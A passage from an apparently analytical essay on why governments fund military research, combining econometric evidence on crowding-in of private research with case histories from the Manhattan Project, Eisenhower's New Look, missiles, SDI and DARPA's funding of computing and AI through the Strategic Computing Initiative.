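Such percentages convert into very different sums. In French firms, each additional euro of public money brought about 85 cents of private research. In American aerospace in 2002, about $3 billion of defence research brought $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents per dollar. At the average for all the countries and industries, the same percentage implies $6 per dollar because government pays for only a small part of research in many industries, and finance ministers should treat that figure with caution.

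Simple comparisons of funded and unfunded industries gave a smaller effect than the method based on defence totals. Moretti and colleagues point out that this would happen if governments tended to fund industries whose own research was doing badly. Such a tendency would resemble the motive Kurth called the "bail-out imperative". But errors in the data could also explain the smaller effect, and the result covers all government research money for firms, not only defence money.

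Draca (2012), in *Reagan's Innovation Dividend?*, studied publicly traded American firms using records of every prime contract the Pentagon awarded from 1966 to 2003. He predicted each firm's military sales from the products it had sold to the Pentagon ten years earlier and the Pentagon's current spending on those products. Military sales had twice the effect of civilian sales on patents, which is the advantage ITIF cites, but about the same effect on research that firms paid for themselves.

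Military procurement contributed most early in the Reagan build-up, when it accounted for 11.4% of the increase in patenting and 6.5% of the increase in research, relative to sales. The defence sector made up only about 4% of output. The Pentagon's later cuts in purchases reduced the growth of patents and research relative to sales by about 2%.

Draca measured the effect of purchases, most of which were not research contracts. The way the Pentagon buys weapons helps explain why purchases would lead to research. It holds a design competition for a new system, and the winner can expect years of supply and maintenance orders without competing again, so firms have good reason to pay for research that might help them win. Some of the private research that military spending prompts is therefore meant to win more military money, and its value to anyone else is uncertain.

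The largest effects come from the Second World War. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) uses data on all the inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that Vannevar Bush ran. The agency's contracts created clusters of technology firms across the country, with more new high-tech businesses and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention also shifted permanently towards the technologies the agency had funded.

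### The missing productivity gain

More research helps the economy only if it produces something useful. Economists usually look for the benefit in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Moretti and colleagues found a small positive effect. If an industry's defence research rose by one percentage point of its value added, its annual productivity growth would rise from about 0.98% to 1.06%.

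US defence research rose from 0.45% to 0.60% of GDP in the three years after September 2001. This added an estimated 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. If the extra growth lasted for ten years, output would be about 0.05% higher, while the extra research would still cost 0.15% of GDP every year. The true benefit may be larger, because the estimate covers only a short period and ignores gains in other industries. Even so, defence research would be an expensive way to promote growth.

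Studies of whole economies disagree about the long-run returns to defence research. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, the economists Antolin-Diaz and Surico found in 2025 that sudden increases in military spending raise output and productivity in the long run. They attributed this to a larger share of government spending going to research. Fieldhouse and Mertens's own study found a long-run benefit from civilian research but no clear one from defence research.

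The study used quarterly data from 1948 to 2021 to follow the American economy for up to 15 years after each unexpected change in research appropriations. The amounts of research in the table are per extra dollar of defence or civilian research capital (the accumulated stock of past research). The productivity results are for a 1% rise in the government's total research capital.

| What happened next | After an increase in defence research | After an increase in civilian research |
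|---|---|---|
| Firms' own research capital | Up to 85 cents more after about five years, later up to 88 cents less | Up to 20 cents more |
| Other federal research capital | Up to 93 cents more civilian research | Up to 34 cents less defence research |
| Business productivity | No clear gain within 15 years | About 0.2% higher by the end of 15 years |

These results conflict less with the other studies than they appear to. Moretti and colleagues measured private research one year after the government money, while Fieldhouse and Mertens found an increase that later reversed. Their results would show strong crowding in if they covered only the first five years. Fieldhouse and Mertens's main estimates also show productivity rising between about two and eight years after a defence increase, which is consistent with the small short-term gains Moretti and colleagues found. However, the rise disappears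 when Fieldhouse and Mertens control for fewer other influences, so it is not very secure.

Military funding can also help one industry at another's expense. If it draws engineers from car makers to aircraft makers, aerospace research will rise relative to car research, but the country may gain little overall. Because Moretti and colleagues compared industries, they would have counted part of such a shift as a benefit. The clusters Gross and Sampat studied might also have attracted some talent from other places, though that would not explain the lasting change in what Americans invented.

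The kind of research also matters, because others can use the results of basic research more widely than those of development. Up to 66 cents of each extra dollar of defence research spending went to development, whereas civilian increases did more for basic research. Secrecy also limits what civilian firms can learn from military work. Large purchases of military equipment followed increases in defence research, as one would expect if the Pentagon was developing weapons it meant to buy.

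The 93 cents of civilian research that accompanied each extra dollar of defence research may help explain Antolin-Diaz and Surico's result. They studied military spending as a whole, and did not separate defence from civilian work when they examined public research. If a scare abroad leads Congress to fund both, as Sputnik did, productivity may rise because of the civilian research, and combining the two would wrongly attribute some of that gain to military spending.

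The estimates for defence research are very imprecise. In one calculation that included both defence and civilian research, the estimated effect on productivity of a 1% rise in government research capital, all of it from defence, ranged from −0.27% to +0.40%. The best estimate for civilian research was +0.10%, well within that range. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore cannot rule out that defence research is as productive as civilian research, or that it lowers productivity. They add that its benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. The wartime clusters were still having an effect after 25 years or more, but the data start in 1948 and don't cover them.

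### Why a return is not a motive

Even a large and certain return would not show why a government had paid for the research. The wartime agency's contracts brought lasting economic benefits, but the government awarded them to win the war. A low return would not rule out an economic motive either, because the government may have hoped for a larger one.

If governments moved money towards the research with the highest returns, that would be evidence of an economic motive. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that civilian research has returned between 140 and 210% a year to the American economy since the Second World War, and conclude that the country has underinvested in it. A government that knew these figures and cared only about growth would have moved money from defence research to civilian research long ago. The underinvestment is only weak evidence against the national-economy account, because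 past legislators did not have the estimates and voters might have refused to pay for the civilian work.

These studies measure patents, private research and business productivity, so none of them tests the cost-of-security account. If research let the navy run a ship with half the crew, the saving would show up in the navy's budget and might leave business productivity unchanged. Military research could therefore be a very good investment for the Pentagon even if it is a poor one for the economy.

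The studies also rely on assumptions about why defence spending changes. Moretti and colleagues assume that changes in a country's total defence research come mainly from events such as wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, and have little to do with the prospects of particular industries. Draca assumes that no firm can influence how much the Pentagon spends on its type of product, for instance by lobbying. If these assumptions are wrong, so are the estimates. Suppose aerospace firms are about to raise their own research spending by 3% because they expect good business, and the same optimism helps them persuade the government to spend 10% more. If the firms' research spending then rises by 5%, only two percentage points of that rise come from the government's money.

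Moretti and colleagues got similar results when they left out the United States or France, or accounted for a government's political leanings. Military spending on wages and non-research purchases did not predict private research, which suggests that firms were not merely responding to larger defence budgets. Draca found no sign that firms in concentrated industries, where lobbying should be easiest, could tilt Pentagon spending in their favour.

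These checks make the estimates more credible, and Draca's is also modest evidence against one form of the domestic-interest account. But citing the studies as proof that fear of war drives military research would be circular, because they assume that outside events drive most changes in the budget. That assumption is also weaker than the threat account. It would still hold if a new president's ideology changed the budget, or if a lobby kept spending high for decades, provided that the lobby's influence did not rise and fall with its industry's fortunes.

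## Case histories from nuclear weapons to satellites

Histories of single projects can often show what budget totals cannot: who asked for the work, what they feared or hoped for, and whether it stopped once the reason for it was gone. The economist Vernon Ruttan assembled a well-known set of these histories, although he was mainly interested in what the spending did for American industry.

### Ruttan's six technologies

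In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Ruttan (2006) argued that American military research and purchases sped up the development of six general-purpose technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. Purchases helped because a large early customer lets manufacturers learn to make a product cheaply. As late as 1960, defence-related buyers bought almost 80% of American semiconductors. In the late 1940s, Boeing doubted that early sales of a jet airliner would cover its development costs. An air force contract for a tanker to refuel B-52 bombers solved the problem, and the work led to the Boeing 707.

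The economist Jurgen Brauer was unconvinced by Ruttan's book and answered it case by case in *Review article* (2007). The table lists some of his objections beside Ruttan's claims.

| Technology | Military contribution, according to Ruttan | Brauer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Government engineers tested and improved every American aircraft used in the Second World War | Civilians led the way, and German airships had carried some 40,000 passengers by 1914 |
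| Nuclear power | The navy's submarine reactor led directly to the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania | Nuclear plants supply only 8% of American energy, so the technology may not be general-purpose |
| Computers | The army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and an air force project helped bring IBM to transistorised machines | Inventors in the United States and Germany had working digital computers in 1941 |
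| Semiconductors | By 1953 the army paid for about half of transistor development at Bell Laboratories | The technology grew out of civilian research on communications |
| Internet | DARPA paid for ARPANET, its forerunner | A civilian science agency could have funded the same research |
| Space | An army rocket launched the first American satellite | A rocket descended from weather research reached orbit six weeks later |

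Ruttan's (2005) boldest claim, in *Military Procurement and Technology Development*, was that nobody would have developed nuclear power at all without military spending. He could not imagine the government committing such resources without the fear of a German bomb, or keeping up the investment into the 1980s without the Cold War.

Ruttan doubted that military money would produce another such technology without a major war. By about 2000, American defence procurement was less than half its 1985 peak. Mergers had cut the number of contractors with sales above $1 billion from fifteen in 1993 to four in 1996. Defence agencies had turned to short-term needs, partly because many strategists thought that wars between great powers had virtually ended. Ruttan did not expect private firms to fill the gap, since few of them can wait ten or twenty years for a return. Recent AI fits that forecast poorly,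 because private firms paid for most of its development without a major war, although they built on decades of DARPA-supported research.

Both of Ruttan's main critics objected to his choice of cases. The economist Robert Higgs, in a review reprinted as Mises Wire's *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, thought Ruttan had picked the six because he already knew government had mattered in them. Higgs added that such stories cannot establish whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Brauer named technologies that owed less to the military and later proved useful to it, such as the shipping container and the electron microscope. He also complained that Ruttan never seriously asked what civilians would have built without military money.

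A history of aircraft research gives a small piece of the missing evidence. Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, a 2015 essay on Ruttan's book, quotes the history's account of how manufacturers in southern California supported a plan for a government-funded wind tunnel at the California Institute of Technology. They would have benefited most from the tunnel but were unwilling to pay for it. When they later had no alternative, they began to build their own. Public money would have replaced private money here, and the firms' support for the plan fits the domestic-interest account.

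These objections weaken Ruttan's conclusions about growth more than his evidence about why governments paid. But the choice of cases also affects conclusions about motive. Studying only technologies that worked tends to make the fears behind them look justified, so the histories should include at least one failure.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb began with physicists who feared a German one. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* recounts how Alexander Sachs, an economist and unofficial adviser to President Roosevelt, brought the president a warning from Albert Einstein in October 1939. Einstein believed that Germany was supporting uranium research and urged the American government to do the same. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which spent $6,000, according to *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* (Blank, 2023).

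Large sums came only after British scientists had reported favourably on the chances of making a bomb; fear of Germany alone had not been enough. Vannevar Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt in October 1941. The president told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without permission, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Roosevelt tentatively approved construction in January 1942, the month after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

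In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones. Wellerstein considers the fear genuine but notes that it also helped Compton get his own project accelerated.

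That same month, the German munitions minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that trying to build an atomic bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its uranium research cost about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2. They think Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940, so the American fear was mistaken but not absurd.

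Germany was in greater danger than the United States by then, yet it spent far less on the bomb. According to the historian Mark Walker, whose interpretation Popp and colleagues partly dispute, a new weapon had little priority while Germany seemed to be winning. When the war turned against Germany in early 1942, the army had to concentrate on short-term projects. This supports the objection to Taylor's theory, which is that danger encourages research only when it is serious but fairly distant.

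The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The speculative research cost far less than the factories. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 63% of the money and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, took 21%. The Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, took 4%, and a separate research and development item took another 4%.

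The government built those factories before it knew which would work best. Oak Ridge used three different methods to enrich uranium, while Hanford made plutonium. A government trying to save money would have tested the methods first and built one plant. Building them all at once made sense if losing time was worse than wasting money, as the threat account predicts. The project was also affordable, at less than 1% of what the Second World War cost the United States, by Brookings' figures.

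The fear of a German bomb faded well before the project ended. The table combines Wellerstein's account of Allied beliefs with the project's progress, mostly as Popp and colleagues describe it.

| Date | Allied beliefs about Germany | State of the American project |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1942 | Fear of a German bomb was at its height | Officials moved from research towards production |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concluded that the German work was going nowhere | Workers were building the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford |
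| June 1944 | The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, described the race with Germany in the past tense | The workforce was near its peak of about 125,000 |
| November 1944 | The head of an Allied scientific mission in Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb | The first Hanford reactor had started two months earlier |
| May 1945 | Germany surrendered | The first test was two months away |

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, argued in early 1944 that the Allies could not dismiss the possibility of a German bomb until they had found another explanation for every sign of one. By the end of that year even the scientists at Los Alamos seem to have realised that Germany would not be the target, but only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left. The target gradually became Japan, which had no atomic bomb for the Allies to deter.

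Fear of a rival's breakthrough therefore explains little of the last year of work on the bomb. Officials had good reason to continue even if they no longer worried about Germany. The United States was still at war, and a finished bomb might end it. By late 1944 the country had also built most of what it needed, so finishing the bomb would cost much less than the work already done.

After Japan surrendered, the project shrank. Groves closed one enrichment plant and put part of another on standby, and many scientists left Los Alamos. DuPont, which ran Hanford, insisted on withdrawing. General Electric replaced it under a contract that also gave the company a government-owned laboratory for pursuing atomic power. By early 1947, according to the Department of Energy, only remnants of the wartime organisation were left. Los Alamos had at least temporarily lost the ability to keep plutonium bombs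 ready for use.

American leaders did not expect war soon. In April 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the Soviet Union would not start a war within five years except by stupidity or blunder (*The Sandia Pioneers*, American Diplomacy, 2002). The Nuclear Museum traces the revival of weapons work to the government's adoption of a policy of containing communism in March 1947 and the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948.

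The decline between the two threats and DuPont's departure suggest that contractors and laboratories did not keep the work going by themselves. But during this decline Groves founded national laboratories at Argonne and Brookhaven to keep the research organisation from breaking up, and both outlasted the Cold War. The revived programme became far larger than the wartime one. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* puts spending through 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars, roughly 250 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

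### Eisenhower's New Look

The United States had already paid for the most expensive part of nuclear deterrence during the Second World War. The Manhattan Project cost an average of $5 billion, in 1996 dollars, for each of the four bombs made by August 1945. But by the end of that year Hanford could produce enough plutonium for another bomb about every ten days, so further bombs cost much less.

Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, built on this advantage with the New Look, his policy of relying on nuclear retaliation instead of large armies. The policy's aim, stated in a National Security Council paper of October 1953, was to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy. National defence spending fell from about $53 billion in fiscal year 1953 to $43 billion in 1955. Between 1953 and 1960, the army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers to fewer than 900,000,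 while the nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,200 weapons to more than 18,000.

The Korean War ended in July 1953, so some of the savings would have come under any policy. But the army kept shrinking for years after the armistice, even as the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. The Soviet threat explains why Eisenhower wanted deterrence, but not why he wanted fewer soldiers and more warheads. The cost-of-security account would predict that preference.

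Many of the new nuclear weapons took over work that soldiers and guns had done. According to NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear risks, 36% of the warheads the United States produced were for battlefield use. Another 17% were for shooting down aircraft and missiles or attacking submarines.

The economic argument for replacing soldiers with warheads weakened as Soviet nuclear forces grew. A threat to destroy Soviet cities over a small war is hard to believe if the Soviet Union can destroy American cities in return. Army leaders had raised this objection early, though they also wanted to regain the troops they had lost. President Kennedy enlarged the army to more than a million by mid-1962, partly because of a crisis over Berlin, but he did not cut the nuclear arsenal to pay for it. The stockpile kept growing until the late 1960s, so the country was paying for both soldiers and warheads.

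### Missiles, satellites and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Many Americans concluded that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach them. According to Ruttan, Eisenhower was less alarmed. American U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union for more than a year, and Eisenhower thought Sputnik set a useful precedent for sending satellites over other countries. The Central Intelligence Agency, the air force and several contractors were already working on Corona, a secret satellite for photographing Soviet territory, so Sputnik cannot have prompted American satellite research. That research probably began because the United States wanted to watch a dangerous rival.

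Eisenhower wanted the first American satellite to be a scientific project separate from missile work. The government chose Vanguard, a rocket descended from weather research, and assigned it to the Naval Research Laboratory. Brauer recounts that the army's missile agency, which employed the German rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, still pressed for a part in the satellite work. A Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in December 1957, and the army launched a satellite on January 31, 1958. Vanguard succeeded on March 17. Judging by those dates, rivalry between the services brought the first American satellite forward by about six weeks.

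Rivalry between the army and the air force made the missile programme more expensive. The two services had developed similar intermediate-range missiles, the Jupiter and the Thor, with Chrysler and Douglas as the main contractors. After Sputnik the Pentagon ordered both into production. Both had already flown successfully, so there was less need for duplication as insurance against failure, the purpose it had served at Oak Ridge. The Soviet threat gave the Pentagon a reason to buy an intermediate-range missile, but the interests of the two services better explain why it bought two.

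In the late 1950s, air force officers and several Democratic senators warned that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range missiles than the United States. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. That August, the first fully successful Corona satellite flight photographed more territory than all the U-2 missions over the Soviet Union combined. In September 1961, American intelligence put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and the supposed gap disappeared.

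The American missile force kept growing. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, for which Boeing was the main contractor, and air force commanders had asked for even more. Planners still had a reason to build missiles, because they expected the Soviet force to grow. By about 1970 it had overtaken the American one in numbers, though it may have grown partly in response to Minuteman, as Richardson's model would suggest. The false alarm and the interests of the air force probably enlarged a programme that the United States would have wanted anyway.

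### Star Wars and other failures

President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, hoping to make nuclear missiles useless. The United States already faced a Soviet arsenal, but no new Soviet weapon prompted the speech, and few of Reagan's officials knew about it in advance. The United States spent roughly $30 billion over the next decade without deploying a defence, so it never had a system to which it could apply Nitze's cost test. Brauer used the programme as a counterexample to Ruttan's six successes, and Ruttan acknowledged that the programme had produced no new general-purpose technology.

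The programme's purpose changed as the Soviet Union weakened. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed its aim to stopping accidental or limited attacks. The Clinton administration dropped the name in 1993 and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. Research continued, and missile defence received the large increase that Trajtenberg recorded between 2001 and 2003.

The research kept its funding while the enemies it was meant to counter changed, as one would expect if the domestic-interest account were right. This does not prove that contractors and officials were inventing reasons to keep their work, because each new purpose answered a real danger, such as the missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War.

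In *Defence Economics and Innovation* (2024), Dall'Agnol explains why large American defence projects succeed or fail using three factors: external threat, technological feasibility and political consensus. Feasibility means that the project can meet its technical and operational goals. Consensus means broad agreement within and between Congress and the executive. Dall'Agnol argues that a project needs both feasibility and consensus to succeed, and that the two together are enough. A high threat makes success much more likely but is not essential.

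The model's success criteria include cost, schedule, performance, the government's need for the weapon and results in operation. Dall'Agnol gives cost and schedule less weight than the others, because governments will accept a late, expensive weapon if they urgently need it. He tested the model on the B-2 stealth bomber, the F-35 fighter and the army's Future Combat Systems. The air force, navy and marines share the F-35. Future Combat Systems was a family of networked vehicles and sensors that the government cancelled in 2009.

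| Project | External threat | Political consensus | Technological feasibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Combat Systems | Low | Medium to low | Low | Unsuccessful |
| B-2 | High to low | Medium to low | Low to high | Closer to failure |
| F-35 | Low to high | Medium to high | Medium to high | Closer to success |

The B-2's technology improved while the threat declined. The bomber worked and flew in combat, but the Soviet Union no longer existed and Congress lost interest in buying the planned number. This suggests that threat strongly affects the scale of a weapons program, even when the technology works.

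The F-35 went billions of dollars over budget and fell seven years behind schedule, yet Congress kept paying for it. Dall'Agnol attributes the continued funding mainly to the growing threat from China and Russia and the lack of a good alternative. The programme's contractors also had facilities in the states or districts of as many as 90 senators and 424 representatives. In 2021, 20 senators and 132 representatives signed letters supporting the programme. Their support fits the domestic-interest account as well as the threat account. Dall'Agnol accepts that jobs and campaign support played a part, but does not think they would have been enough on their own.

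The model has a circularity problem. Nobody can know in advance whether an innovative project is feasible, and any project that succeeds was feasible. Dall'Agnol tries to avoid this by tracking expert judgements during the project. Consensus raises a similar problem, because one criterion of success is that the government needs the weapon, and a government that needs a weapon will tend to agree on funding it. Three cases are also too few to establish that any factor is necessary.

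### Start, scale and persistence

The older cases fit the model only in part. It would have correctly predicted the failure of the Strategic Defense Initiative, because the technology was immature and many members of Congress opposed it. However, it does not explain why the research continued after that failure. The Manhattan Project succeeded without broad agreement in Congress because wartime secrecy and the president's authority took its place. Almost nobody in Congress knew about the project, and when Stimson briefed a few selected members in February 1944, construction of the plants was well under way.

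Dall'Agnol's factors also concern how a project turns out more than why a government starts it. The table therefore lists the motives that best fit the start, scale and persistence of each older case.

| Case | Start | Scale | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Threat: fear of a German bomb | Threat: saving time mattered more than saving money | War with Japan and the low cost of finishing, then decline until the Cold War |
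| New Look | Cost of security: cheaper deterrence against an existing threat | Cost of security: warheads replaced soldiers | Mixed: the army grew again but the warheads remained |
| Missiles and satellites | Threat: Soviet weapons and the need to watch them | Threat, enlarged by a false alarm and by rivalry between services | Expected Soviet growth and domestic interest |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Threat: a president's hope of escaping Soviet missiles | Threat, with doubtful feasibility | New dangers and domestic interest, which are hard to separate |

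The national-economy account does not appear in the table. Eisenhower wanted to protect the economy from military spending, which is almost the opposite of using military spending to promote growth. The government encouraged civilian nuclear power after 1953, under pressure from Congress and the power industry, but by then the military had paid for the basic technology.

Some mistaken fears were easier to correct than others. Satellites could photograph missile launchers, so fear of a missile gap lasted only a few years. In 1942 no photograph could have shown whether a few German physicists were close to a bomb, and Groves remained unsure until Allied troops captured their laboratories. The threat from a rival's research is hardest to check while the research is still small, which is also when a government must decide whether to start its own.

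## Military funding of computing and AI from the 1960s to the 2010s

Computer science is the closest precedent for military funding of general machine intelligence, because the Pentagon funded research on thinking machines for decades without knowing whether anyone could build one. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces the concept of AI to the private sector but says the field grew largely because of public money, most of it from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department.

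In the early 1950s, the danger of Soviet bombers with nuclear weapons led the US Air Force to fund SAGE, a network of computers that took in radar data and directed fighter aircraft. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes machines that weighed 275 tons a pair and drew enough power for a town of 15,000. (DARPA commissioned the book as a history of one of its later programmes, but then withdrew its support and never gave Roland and Shiman full access to its records.) The threat of war readily explains SAGE, but it explains less of the military funding that followed.

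### Licklider's open-ended funding

In 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) opened an Information Processing Techniques Office. Its original mandate, according to Living Internet's *IPTO*, was to extend the work on SAGE to other military command systems. But its first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, wanted people and computers to work together interactively, at a time when most users handed in punched cards and came back later for the results. *J.C.R. Licklider’s Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes how he steered the office towards time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and towards "a network of thinking centers".

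Licklider and his successors gave most of the money to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and asked for little in return. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, said of ARPA's 1960s officials that "they didn't have any control over the money they'd given us". Researchers told the agency their plans in general terms and then did what they thought was right. The office funded only basic research in that decade.

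The office funded better ways of using any computer for any purpose, as well as AI research not aimed at a particular military task.

Fear of the Soviet Union explains why the office existed, and Licklider sincerely believed that military uses would follow from good computing, but neither fact explains his choice of projects. The domestic-interest account helps explain it, since the officials came from the laboratories they funded and usually went back to them. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC, a large programme in time-sharing and AI. He apparently reviewed the proposal alone, and he later became the project's director. Newell said of the AI elite that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves", so the laboratories had little need to lobby the agency. Still, Roland and Shiman found few complaints of favouritism even among outsiders, and they note that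 Licklider and his successors could have become much richer in business.

The low cost helps explain why nobody stopped them. The office spent less than $1 billion in total in its first two decades. A defence department that spends many times that sum every year can afford to follow the insurance argument and fund a few long shots without examining each one closely.

### ARPANET and the nuclear story

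By the mid-1960s ARPA's computing office had seventeen computer research centres under contract. Large computers were very expensive, and buying them for every centre would have duplicated equipment. Larry Roberts, who joined ARPA from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1966, planned a network that would let researchers in one place use a machine in another. The first four sites joined the network, called ARPANET, in 1969.

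Before ARPANET was built, Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the air force, looked for a way to keep military messages moving after a nuclear attack. He proposed breaking each message into small blocks and sending each block separately through whatever parts of the network still worked. ARPANET used this technique, now called packet switching, and Baran advised the group that drew up its specifications. His work is the source of the popular story that the Pentagon built ARPANET so that its communications would survive a nuclear war.

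But Roberts learned of Baran's work only in October 1967, after he had planned the network and presented the plan to ARPA's contractors. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, had developed packet switching independently. Roberts also started with three universities and the Stanford Research Institute, whereas a network meant to function during a nuclear war would presumably have started with command posts. Roland and Shiman conclude that ARPA developed the network "without direct military support, let alone demand". The builders' account of sharing costly machines therefore explains why ARPA paid for ARPANET much better than Baran's fear of nuclear war does, though that fear helps to explain how the network worked.

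ARPA hoped the network would save on its own research equipment, not on deterrence or fighting power, and the laboratories had not asked for it, so neither of the obvious economic explanations fits perfectly. Many of ARPA's contractors were unenthusiastic because they expected outsiders to use up time on their computers. Roberts won them over by adopting contractor Wesley Clark's suggestion to put a small separate machine at each site to handle the messages. The expected saving also proved less important than Roberts had thought, because the network became popular for electronic mail.

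Military needs had more influence in the 1970s. Moving armies, ships and aircraft cannot connect their computers by telephone line, so ARPA paid for research on sending packets by radio and satellite. Connecting these different networks required common rules. Robert Kahn of DARPA and Vinton Cerf, a computer scientist who later joined him there, wrote the rules that became the basis of the internet, and the military adopted them as a standard in 1980. The wish to serve mobile forces did more to produce this general ability to connect networks than fear of a nuclear attack on the telephone system.

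### The Mansfield Amendment and AI

Licklider's successors lost some of their freedom for reasons that had little to do with computers. During the Vietnam War, students and scientists protested against military research on campuses. Senator Mike Mansfield thought the Pentagon was out of control and wanted civilian agencies to fund basic research instead. In 1969 he attached an amendment to a defence bill that limited the Pentagon to research with a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation", as quoted by The Portal Wiki.

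Congress repealed the provision the following year, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Roberts recalled that the amendment brought more paperwork and more development work, which was easier to defend. He also said officials wrote their submissions to Congress on AI "so that the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations". Much of the research could continue under a new description. Historians should therefore be careful with the military purposes stated in AI proposals after 1969, since the law had made it necessary to state one.

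The larger change in AI funding came when George Heilmeier became DARPA's director in 1975. He required researchers to explain what was new about each project, how he would measure its success and when he could check its progress. He said AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He cut most of the money for speech recognition when it missed its targets, and he promoted a simulated naval command centre that could run war games for the Pacific Fleet. In the early 1970s the office had spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied research, and under Heilmeier those shares roughly reversed.

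It is hard to say how much of this was due to the amendment, since it was in force for only about a year and Heilmeier arrived five years after its repeal. The same post-Vietnam mood in Washington had influenced Heilmeier, but a director with other views might have acted differently. His successor, Robert Fossum, did not share his pessimism about AI and agreed to increase the office's budget again.

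The damage to AI as a field was probably smaller than the complaints suggest. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. Computer science as a whole did very well afterwards. *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?*, published in The Scientist, reports an estimate that support from four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, rose from just over $50 million in 1976 to more than $500 million little more than a decade later, before adjusting for inflation.

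Military funding thus moved from general towards narrow capability, and none of the four accounts explains the move well. The Soviet Union was no less dangerous in 1970, computers had not become a worse investment, and the laboratories that benefited from the old arrangement failed to preserve it. Congress was trying to restrain a department it no longer trusted. A threat account can explain this if fear of a rival determines how much a legislature will spend, while the military's standing at home affects what the legislature will let it study.

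### Strategic Computing and the Japanese rival

DARPA's ambitions became open-ended again in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent an extra $1 billion over ten years trying to achieve machine intelligence. Robert Kahn, then director of Licklider's old office, conceived the programme. He believed that the country leading in information processing would lead the world, and that microelectronics, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He also wanted to restore support for university researchers after years of reduced funding. Roland and Shiman call the programme "a source of patronage for his professional family".

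Kahn pictured a pyramid in which better chips would make faster computers possible, faster computers would run better AI, and AI would make many kinds of military applications possible. His first proposal called for "generic applications", meaning software for abilities such as planning, speech or vision that users could adapt to almost any job. He refused to predict exactly what would come of them, because he thought the research would be unnecessary if anyone could predict its results.

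DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would fund computing research without concrete military demonstrations, so he insisted on including them. The final plan of October 1983 had three, one for each service.

| Demonstration | Service | What the machine had to do | What the plan said it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | About 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second |
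| Pilot's associate | Air force | Help with navigation, communication, tactics and mission strategy | Monitoring of flight systems perhaps 100 times faster than existing systems could manage |
| Battle management | Navy | Estimate enemy forces, propose and simulate strikes, write the plan and explain it | About 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second |

The rules were if-then statements in "expert systems", programs that apply long lists of them to imitate a specialist. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Vision for the land vehicle was harder still, requiring 10 to 100 billion instructions a second when conventional computers could execute 30 to 40 million.

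The demonstrations were narrow, but most of the planned money was for general capability. Kahn's draft of May 1983 allocated $130.5 million of $689 million, about 19%, to applications. Cooper expected the demonstrations to drive the research, while Kahn expected the research to lead to applications on its own. The programme's managers never resolved this disagreement.

The best evidence about motive is how the justification for the American programme changed. In October 1981 the Japanese trade ministry announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. Kahn's first draft, in September 1982, justified the American programme as a response to Japan, which had overtaken the United States in memory chips and now seemed to want to do the same in AI. By the draft of May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival, but the core research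 areas had stayed the same.

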